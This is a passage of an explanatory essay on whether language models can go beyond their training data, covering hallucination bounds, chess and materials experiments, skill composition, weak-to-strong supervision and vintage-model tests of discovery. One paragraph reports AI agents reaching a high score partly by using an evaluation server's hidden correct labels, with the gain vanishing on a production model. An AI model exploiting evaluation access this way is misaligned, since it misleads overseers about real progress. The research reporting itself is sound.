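If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model makes one false statement per discovery, and if each has a 10% chance, it makes nine. A model could improve this ratio by making only the statements that are more likely to be true, but then its discoveries would be closer to what people already know.

The monofact rate also limits how often the model makes discoveries at all. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data, the expected probability that a generated statement is a discovery is at most

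$$\beta\left(\hat\mu+\mathrm{CE}+\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

where CE is the calibration error and $N$ the number of documents. Take $\beta=0.5$ and keep the other numbers from before: a monofact rate of 0.2, a calibration error of 0.02, a million documents and $\delta=0.05$. The square root comes to 0.0035, so the upper bound is $0.5\times(0.2+0.02+0.0035)$, or about 0.11. At most about one generated statement in nine would be a discovery.

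There is also a lower bound:

$$\alpha(1-\rho)\left(\hat\mu-\mathrm{CE}-\frac{3e^{-m}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here $m$ plays the role of $s$ above, and $\rho$ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and half of the unseen statements fall outside, the same numbers give a lower bound of about 0.009. If all of the unseen statements fall outside, the bound is zero and the model is back in Kalai and Vempala's setting. The gap between 0.009 and 0.11 is wide, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate in practice.

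The definition of calibration groups statements by the probability the model gives them. Both bounds also assume that no group contains both a frontier statement and one from the training data. This seems doubtful, because a good model might well give a plausible conjecture about the same probability as an obscure fact that appeared once in its training data.

The framework's upper bound applies to discoveries that the existing data leave uncertain, such as whether an untested compound is stable. It does not cover AI proofs of open conjectures, because the probability that a statement is true "given the training data" ignores how hard that is to work out. If the data include the axioms, every provable theorem has a probability of 1 and counts as settled, even if mathematicians have long failed to prove it.

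### Tests on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether a higher monofact rate leads to more discoveries. They fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 1.

In the materials task, the model had to give a material's exact formula from a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. The training materials came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database. The test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers trained the model first on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with written reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

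Each model had 16 attempts per material and succeeded if any of them was right. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate was 21.3% at a monofact rate of 0, 22.5% at 0.5 and 27.8% at 1. Without the crystal structure, the success rate was lower throughout but rose by about the same amount, from 13.9% to 20.6%.

In the genomics task, each model received a sequence of 200 DNA bases and had to find the single edit that would change the sequence's regulatory activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. Discoveries again rose steadily with the monofact rate, for both models and with either one attempt or 16.

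Training sets with more once-seen items are usually more varied, so the researchers tested whether variety explained the result. They built sets that all had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and the success rate still rose with the monofact rate. When they trained for three or five passes through the data instead of one, the calibration error grew with the monofact rate and the success rate stayed roughly flat. The theory predicts this weaker relationship because calibration error lowers the guaranteed minimum.

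These results support the practical claim that rare examples help, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. In the materials experiment, a "fact seen once" was a combination of elements that appeared once, whereas the theorem is about individual statements. The theorem also assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, and here they didn't, since about 72% of the test materials had element combinations absent from training.

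On held-out materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and false answers both increased with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, 98% to 99% of the models' answers were new at every monofact rate. Training on more examples that appeared only once didn't raise the share of new answers, but it did make more of them correct. The upper bound doesn't explain that improvement.

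The word "discovery" also overstates what the model did in the materials task. The model was given the compound's elements and only had to find their proportions, and the material had already been recorded.

### Experiments, search and verifiers

The Kalai–Vempala bound and its extension apply to a model that draws statements from a fixed distribution, without a prompt. People who use AI for research can also test what the model proposes, which makes a high ratio of false statements to discoveries much less of a problem. With nine false statements per discovery, a reader who believed everything would be wrong 90% of the time, but a laboratory that could cheaply test ten candidates would expect to find one that works.

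The upper bound of 0.11 also applies to a single draw. If a model reached that rate and its draws were independent, 40 draws would have a 99% chance of including at least one discovery. The bound therefore limits how efficiently a model guesses, but not what it can eventually find with a verifier.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a follow-up by Kalai, Vempala and colleagues, applies a more general analysis of errors to models that reason and models that look things up. Neither ability guarantees correct answers. Correctness depends on whether something reliably separates true candidate answers from false ones.

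A laboratory experiment does this by bringing in new information about the world, so the data processing inequality no longer confines the system to its original data. A proof checker brings in no new information in Shannon's sense, since the axioms already determine which proofs are valid. It helps because checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. (Whether reinforcement learning on such checks can teach a model answers it would never have produced is a separate question, with its own theorem.)

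A model might improve without outside help if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) start from the conjecture that this gap is why models improve by training on their own outputs, and they use its size to estimate how far the improvement can go.

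Outside verification can greatly improve a model whose own checks are poor. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a learner had to continue data produced by a hidden mechanism. When it trained only on its own outputs, its accuracy ended at 0.538, about where it started. With an independent verifier, its accuracy reached 0.990, and it recovered the exact mechanism in 87.5% of cases.

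## Experiments in which a model outperforms its teachers

These theorems don't rule out a model outperforming the people it learned from, and a 2024 chess experiment produced a clear case. The commenter titotal had argued that a model trained on human games would play no better than humans. Zhang and colleagues trained such models and found that whether they play better than the people they learned from depends on how they choose among the moves they predict.

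### Chess models trained on weak players

The researchers used about a billion games that people played on the chess website Lichess in 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters, each one only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict game records one character at a time, without being given the rules, the board position or the players' ratings. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed five times to produce a legal move.

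The results depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random as it rises. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for the players. At 0.001, it almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability. At this low temperature, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model capped at 1000 was thus rated about 500 points above the best players in its data, enough to expect roughly 95% of the points in a match against them. The model capped at 1500 never exceeded its cap.

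### Why a low temperature helps

A perfectly trained model could not have done this at a temperature of 1. Suppose $k$ players are equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The best prediction of the next move is then the average of their move probabilities, $\bar f=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. If $R$ is the average reward, such as the chance of winning, then

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

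so the model is exactly as good as the average player.

A temperature $\tau$ below 1 changes the probabilities. In the usual form, it raises each one to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_\tau(y)=\frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}q(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose the model gives the best move a probability of 0.6 and two other moves 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers to 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum of 0.44 gives the best move a probability of 0.82. At a temperature of 0.25, its probability is 0.98.

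Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats all its experts at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most likely move would beat the best expert. The theorem doesn't establish whether the most likely move is good, but it can be good even when every expert plays badly. For example, suppose one expert chooses the best move 40% of the time, blunder A 55% and blunder B 5%, while another chooses the best move 40% of the time, blunder A 5% and blunder B 55%. Each expert's most frequent move is a blunder, but the average gives 40% to the best move and 30% to each blunder, so a model that always plays the most likely move always chooses the best one.

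If the players share an error, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to repeat it. For example, if a popular blunder has probability 0.6 and the best move 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the best move's probability to 0.09, and a temperature of 0.25 cuts it to about 0.01. Low temperature works like a majority vote, so it removes mistakes only when different players make different ones.

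The gain in chess came mostly from a few positions. In games played by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. The model also played Stockfish's first choice more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. This pattern fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, and don't all blunder in the same way.

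Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed because a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player who makes random slips, whereas a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who does. Consistent with this, in positions that came up more than 100 times, the players' choices were less varied in the datasets with higher caps. But this comparison covers only three datasets, and the common positions are mostly openings and endgames. A simpler possibility is that a network of this size can't play much better than 1500 without being given the board position, in which case the models would have stopped near that rating however varied their data were.

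### Choosing whom to believe

Abreu and colleagues treat the majority vote, which they call skill denoising, as one of three ways a model can outperform every teacher. The other two are skill selection, in which the model relies on the right expert for each question, and skill generalization, in which it combines knowledge that no single expert had.

They tested all three on a network of facts that had the structure of real Wikidata data but used invented names, so no model could already know the facts. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about the invented entities, and a pretrained model learned from the paragraphs.

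In the denoising experiment, each expert had the correct answer for only 20% of the facts and a random wrong answer for each of the rest. GPT-2 trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it did only about as well as a single expert. The experts' wrong answers varied, so the correct answer was often still the most common one.

Selection can work even where people share misconceptions, if they write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

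$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's reward on question $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the chance that a text on $x$ came from $a$. In other words, whoever is better on a subject must tend to write more of the text about it.

Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from the two fields, each scores 50%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text will score $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1$, or 74%. If they wrote equal amounts about everything, the model will score 50%. In the first case, the model beats both experts without a low temperature. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that every expert was equally likely to have answered any question.

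The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas. Each expert knew 1% of all the facts in one version and 10% in another. The experts mostly wrote about what they knew, and with enough of them, the model came close to perfect accuracy in both versions.

A learner can estimate expertise directly if each example is labeled with who produced it. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) trained a system to estimate the best action and each demonstrator's skill in each situation at the same time. On tasks that included robot control and chess endgames, it could outperform even the best demonstrator. The method assumes that demonstrators act at random when they go wrong.

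A newer method, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption. All demonstrators can share the same bad habits, as long as some have them more than others. In the hardest test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the best policy. A majority vote would do badly on such data. The method still performed about as well as methods trained on the good actions alone, although its training also included practice on the task.

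The method learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, which lets it separate two kinds of behavior that the demonstrators mix in different proportions. The demonstrations contain nearly all the information the learner needs, but they don't show which kind of behavior is good, so the researchers had to ask an expert. In principle, a single question is enough.

### Combining facts that no expert had together

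Skill generalization is harder. For example, a model may have to say where an opera's composer was born when one expert knows who composed the opera and another knows the composer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and on 80,000 chains of two facts known by the same expert. They then tested it on chains that combined facts from different experts.

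The model knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in many ways raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it scored above 60%.

This bears on Christiano's question of whether a model does its most useful thinking internally or in the reasoning it writes out. Here, writing out the reasoning clearly helped. Abreu and colleagues point out that it also turned the problem into an easier kind of problem. Once the model has written the composer's name, one expert could answer the question that remains.

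### Combinations that no one wrote down

The opera question joins two facts. A language model constantly has to join skills too, such as using a metaphor while making a logical argument about gardening. The number of possible combinations grows very fast. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about $4\times10^{14}$ ways to choose four, or about 70 for each of the 5.9 trillion tokens Olmo 3 was pretrained on. A model that can handle a random combination of four skills has probably never seen an example of that combination.

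Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, explain why ordinary training might produce this ability. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes a random handful of skills, and that a model's rate of misunderstanding rises and falls with its divergence, the part of the loss that training can remove. If a new model has half the divergence of an old one, it misunderstands about half as many texts. When texts are joined in pairs, and a pair counts as failed if the model misunderstands either text, the new model fails on pairs about as often as the old one failed on single texts. Each pair draws on twice as many random skills, so the guarantee that the old model had for single skills now holds for pairs of skills.

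The argument assumes a scaling law (a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size and data) under which making both the model and its data ten times larger roughly halves the divergence. Each tenfold increase should therefore double the number of skills that a model can combine at a given level of competence. The argument also assumes that skills mix randomly. It shows that low loss on new text implies competence at new combinations, but it doesn't explain how a network achieves that loss, and it doesn't cover text unlike the training data.

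Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested the idea on chatbots. They collected 101 language skills with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 fairly rare topics. Each chatbot had to write a short text on a random topic that showed $k$ random skills in at most $k-1$ sentences. One prompt asked for a text about dueling with a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote a duelist's boast that victory was as certain as a falling object's landing, but needed a second try to get the sentence count right. When the researchers took the test themselves with four skills, they averaged more than seven minutes per question.

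GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 52% of combinations of four and 29% of combinations of six. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and only the best of three attempts counted. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters earned full marks on 28% of combinations of two skills and 2% of combinations of three.

To check whether GPT-4 could have been copying, Yu and colleagues estimated how many of the combinations its training text might have contained. If an average skill appears in a share $p_s$ of sentences, an average topic in a share $p_t$, and the training text has $L$ sentences, then the share of combinations that appear with the given topic is at most about

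$$p_s^{\,k}\,p_t\,L$$

They used $p_s=0.0144$, $p_t=0.0022$ and $L=5\times10^{10}$, which give 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. On a stricter version of the test, which left out common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill in the text, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of combinations of five and 8% of combinations of six. Even if GPT-4 had copied every combination available to copy, about two fifths of its successes with five skills and nearly all of those with six would have been new.

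The result for five skills is shaky because it rests on at most 100 combinations, and the researchers had to use a public collection of text in place of GPT-4's training data. They also assumed that skills occur independently, which they checked only for pairs. A textbook on rhetoric would violate that assumption. With six skills, the margin is so large that these problems matter much less.

Models can also improve at combining skills in general. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned smaller models on about 14,000 texts by GPT-4 that combined at most three skills. The combinations used only literary and rhetorical skills. The test combined other kinds, such as logic and common sense, which had appeared only one at a time in the fine-tuning texts. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters went from 4% to 37% on combinations of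 three of these skills. Training on single-skill texts alone raised it only to 5%, so the model had learned something about combining skills. With four skills, more than any fine-tuning text combined, it went from 1% to 9%, and with five it reached only 2%.

Later work found clearer limits. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave open models prompts with examples of separate new skills and asked the models to combine the skills. The models mostly failed to recognize which examples belonged to which step. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in patterns missing from its training, but *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found little transfer when the harder task also needed a new operation. For example, a model that had practiced the basic skills for sorting numbers into a tree gained little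 on trees of points in space, which also require splitting the points along a chosen dimension.

### Strong students with weak teachers

In all these experiments, the model learned from many teachers or from a wide range of text. In late 2023 a team at OpenAI asked what happens when the only teacher for a task is a single weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how humans might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured the "performance gap recovered":

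$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher typically closed about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, students closed almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could close more than 40% of it when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually closed about 10% of the gap.

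Training rewarded the students for matching their teachers' labels, including the mistakes, so with unlimited data a student would become a perfect copy of its teacher. In practice, fine-tuning was short, and some students got better at first and then worse as they began to fit the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did. Another training objective rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers when they contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest gap between student and teacher.

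Trusting the student's own answers makes sense only if the student already knows a good deal about the task, as it did in these experiments. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of the tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. The students had read large amounts of text by people who could do these tasks better than the weak teacher could, a problem that Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage." From the weak labels, the student mainly learned which of its abilities to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that weak labels can bring out features that the student learned in pretraining.

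Since then, researchers have mostly looked for better ways to decide which labels to trust. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student determines when it needs the teacher's label. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate network that uses the teacher's internal values to predict whether each label is correct. A student trained only on the trusted labels did nearly as well as one trained on correct labels, and could then teach an even larger student.

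AI agents have also worked on the problem. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the company's researchers spent a week on the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their result is less impressive because they could score their methods on an evaluation server. The student never trained on the correct labels, but those labels guided the search for a way to train it. The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the resulting method on a production model.

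### How far beyond the teachers

In most of these experiments, a model could not go beyond the combined knowledge of its sources. Every answer in the invented world of Abreu and colleagues followed from facts that some expert knew, and they say that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. Every skill in Skill-Mix had a description on Wikipedia. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student's score is a fraction of what the same model achieves with correct labels, and its pretraining text already covered the tasks. The models outperformed each teacher, and some combined parts of their training data in ways that nobody had written down.

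The chess experiment is different because Stockfish can measure play much stronger than any in the training games. A model that had worked out strong chess from weak games could have scored 2000 or more. The models reached only about 1500, which a committee of 1000-rated players voting on every move might also have reached. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

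## Experiments that withhold the answer from the model

None of the models in these experiments had to come up with an idea that was missing from all of its sources. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't come up with new scientific principles. His argument rests on one case, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. Researchers can test such claims by keeping a known discovery out of a model's training data, or by inventing a world with laws that nobody has written about.

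### Einstein's jump

Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and it is the only kind that guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. For example, if rain wets the street and it is raining, the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many cases, such as a long run of rainy days with wet streets. Abduction invents a hypothesis to explain an observation, such as guessing from a wet street that it rained.

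One popular view in AI, championed by the researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, treats scientific discovery as induction, in which a scientist looks for the shortest program that reproduces the observations. Zahavy objects that Einstein had almost nothing to gain from this approach. When he started working on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory predicted nearly everything correctly. The only known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had hardly any to reduce, and might have added Vulcan to its model rather than revise its assumptions about space and time. Much of the evidence for Einstein's theory, such as the bending of starlight by the Sun, came only after he had published it.

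Zahavy thinks deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because deduction starts from axioms that Einstein didn't have yet. Einstein got one by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. From this he concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks this step depended on simulating bodily sensations, so a model that has only read text can't take it. He suggests giving AI systems interactive simulated worlds where they could run such thought experiments.

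He accepts that a model could do much of the rest. Given Einstein's assumptions, a current model could plausibly derive the theory, and might avoid a mistake that cost Einstein two years. (In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann abandoned a nearly correct equation because they wrongly believed that it didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.)

The point about prediction errors applies to a system that fits planetary positions, but a language model predicts what physicists write, including about problems in their theories. Newton's gravity acted at a distance, which clashed with the newer theory of electromagnetism, where forces spread through fields. Zahavy thinks a model could find this kind of contradiction in the literature, much as it might find a bug in code. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper on automated discovery, describes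 four similar cases from particle physics, including the Higgs boson, in which physicists introduced an idea to repair a problem inside existing theory and experiments confirmed it years or decades later. A researcher can therefore learn from a contradiction that something is wrong even when the data don't show it. But one historical case can't settle whether a model could also find the right principle to remove the contradiction.

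### Replies to Zahavy

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that language models lack abduction but reject Zahavy's explanation. Their counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of

$$E = h\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency of the light and $h$ is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot body would give off an infinite amount of energy at high frequencies. Under Planck's rule, one unit of high-frequency light takes more energy than is usually available, so the total stays finite. Planck reached this rule through mathematics, without imagining any bodily experience.

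Balani and Panda also summarize two earlier replies. Zheng-Xin replied that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from quantum field theory and a hypothetical particle that carries gravity. (Einstein couldn't have done this in 1915, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet.) Farmer replied that some abduction consists of recognizing that two separately developed ideas are the same, which a diagram can reveal without any bodily experience. The equivalence principle may be an example.

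Balani and Panda's explanation is that a system gives up a rule only when being wrong carries a physical penalty, and that a transformer with fixed parameters faces none. They cite a result in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as tasks became causally harder, while the entropy of the model's output hardly changed. Staying that confident while accuracy fell means the model was badly calibrated, but it doesn't show that the model would need a physical penalty to do better. Planck's brain presumably used about the same amount of energy whether he believed the wrong theory or the right one.

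Their historical claim that Planck had no dataset to compress is also doubtful. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, group his early radiation formula with Kepler's laws, as equations that fitted data before anyone could explain them. Planck seems to have used induction to find the formula and abduction to explain it.

Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks the ability to ask the right questions and invent principles to guide a theory. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They list examples by AI for solutions and equations, but put a question mark for frameworks. They attribute this recent trend partly to developers' choice to concentrate on systems that predict well, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. If so, the lack of AI-made frameworks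 is weak evidence of what systems built to look for principles could do.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also describe discovery as abduction, but they don't think language models lack it. If a discovery is a plausible guess that turns out to be true, the useful thing to know is how good a model's guesses are, and experiments can measure that.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed giving an AI system only the knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) mentions his proposal as one use for "vintage" language models, which learn only from historical text.

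Einstein had his idea about the falling observer in 1907 and published it well before 1911. If a model is trained on text up to 1911, that text could already include the equivalence principle, which is the step Zahavy thinks a language model can't take. The model would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and the final equations, but Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do that, so passing the test wouldn't refute him. A test of his claim would need training text that stops before 1907 or leaves out Einstein's papers on gravity.

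The prompt can also give away the answer. Someone who asks a model how gravity might be related to acceleration has already done part of Einstein's work. Even a neutral request for a better theory of gravity implies that Newton's theory needs replacing, which few physicists believed at the time.

### Models trained on old text

Levine and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter vintage model, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie's cutoff is too late for the 1911 test because its training text includes years of discussion of relativity. Researchers could test it on later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but the published results concern simpler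 abilities.

One experiment measured how surprising Talkie found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The measure is the number of bits per byte of text:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

For example, if a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of $2^{-120}$, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This fits a model that has no information about events after its cutoff. However, surprise is a poor measure of foresight, because descriptions of later events also contain unfamiliar names and words. A model that had correctly predicted that people would reach the Moon would still give the word "NASA" a low probability.

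Another experiment tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after their cutoff. The researchers put example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a standard programming test. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, though they slowly improved with more training computation. All of their correct programs were either very simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example.

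In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence for that is weak, because Talkie had 100 attempts and the prompt contained a nearly complete solution. Still, Talkie correctly changed a program in a notation that none of its sources had used.

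Talkie also did worse than its modern twin on standard tests of language models. When the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Much of the remaining gap may come from transcription errors, because software had to read the old texts from scanned pages. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A vintage model may therefore fail at something because its training text was garbled.

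GPT-1900 is a smaller vintage model, with 3.3 billion parameters, trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its cutoff is early enough to test it on both relativity and quantum theory. Its developer asked it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by treating light as packets of energy. The model's answers were partly right, but its developer had doubts about how much they showed.

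*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It compares several vintage models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, most of which have four options. GPT-1900 answered 23.9% correctly, about the same as guessing. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, scored 27.9%. Talkie scored 35.6%, while a modern model less than a third of its size scored 51.6%. Some of the questions may assume modern knowledge, but a model that does no better than chance on school science is a poor test of whether language models can discover relativity.

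### Leaks from the future

If a vintage model produced a later theory, the researchers would have to rule out that its training text had described the theory. Archives sometimes record the wrong date, and old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes. A single footnote about relativity might be enough to spoil a test of discovery. An earlier version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though the researchers filtered the text for anachronisms.

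Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices from TypewriterLM's training text, but they consider it hard to remove every leak of later information. They also tested the model on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its measured surprise rose for events after its training cutoff, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat. This suggests that the training text as a whole contains little later information, but an average over thousands of events could easily miss a leak about one theory.

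Modern knowledge can also get in when developers turn the base model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate how well Talkie followed instructions and trained Talkie to get better ratings, which raised its average from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They then trained it on conversations between Talkie and another Claude model. They acknowledge that this influences Talkie's behavior in anachronistic ways, and the smaller version answered in lists after this training. The more serious risk for a test of discovery is that a judge whose training data covers relativity may give higher ratings to answers that slightly resemble it. Training on those ratings could then lead the model to the theory one step at a time.

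Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by taking every sample answer from documents written before 1913 and allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of common function words. Claude still wrote some of the questions, and a modern model helped select the examples. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use vintage models as the judges.

A larger vintage model would make failures more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026, and they estimate that well over a trillion tokens of historical text are available. But *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, was published in September and still used the 13-billion-parameter Talkie. On its knowledge questions, Talkie's chatbot version scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. The modern model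 is much more capable, but researchers can't use it for the 1911 test because its training data includes the answer.

### Disguising a known discovery

Researchers can also disguise a discovery that is in a modern model's training data. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a model with 20 billion parameters compared two rival accounts of the same evidence and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, a supposed medium for light. The researchers presented each pair first with the real names and then with meaningless names in their place. They ran each version 12 times. Random guessing would score 50%.

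| Episode | Real names | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or gray dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer instead of judging the evidence. The one exception, relativity, seems to support this, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. When the researchers also withheld the statistics on how well each account fitted the evidence, the overall score was 53%, so those statistics had made little difference.

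This explanation fits the invented episodes less well, because the model got 83% of them right with the names in place even though they had no history for it to remember. Meaningful names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by indicating what kind of thing each quantity was. A physicist would probably also do worse if arbitrary labels replaced "mass" and "light". The experiment shows that this model relied heavily on names, but it covers only one fairly small model and five episodes.

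### Worlds with invented laws

In an invented world, a model cannot recall the answers from its training, and the test needs no old text. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, describes such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Albert, a system built around a language model, had up to 24 hours to discover the rules. It repeatedly proposed hypotheses, chose one to test, ran an experiment with the world's simulated instruments and recorded the results. Each language model had three runs per world, and only the best run counted.

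OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and four of the five in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all five in the causal world but only two in chemistry. In each of the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, neither model found more than three. In total, GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the 25 rules, and Gemini at most about 16.

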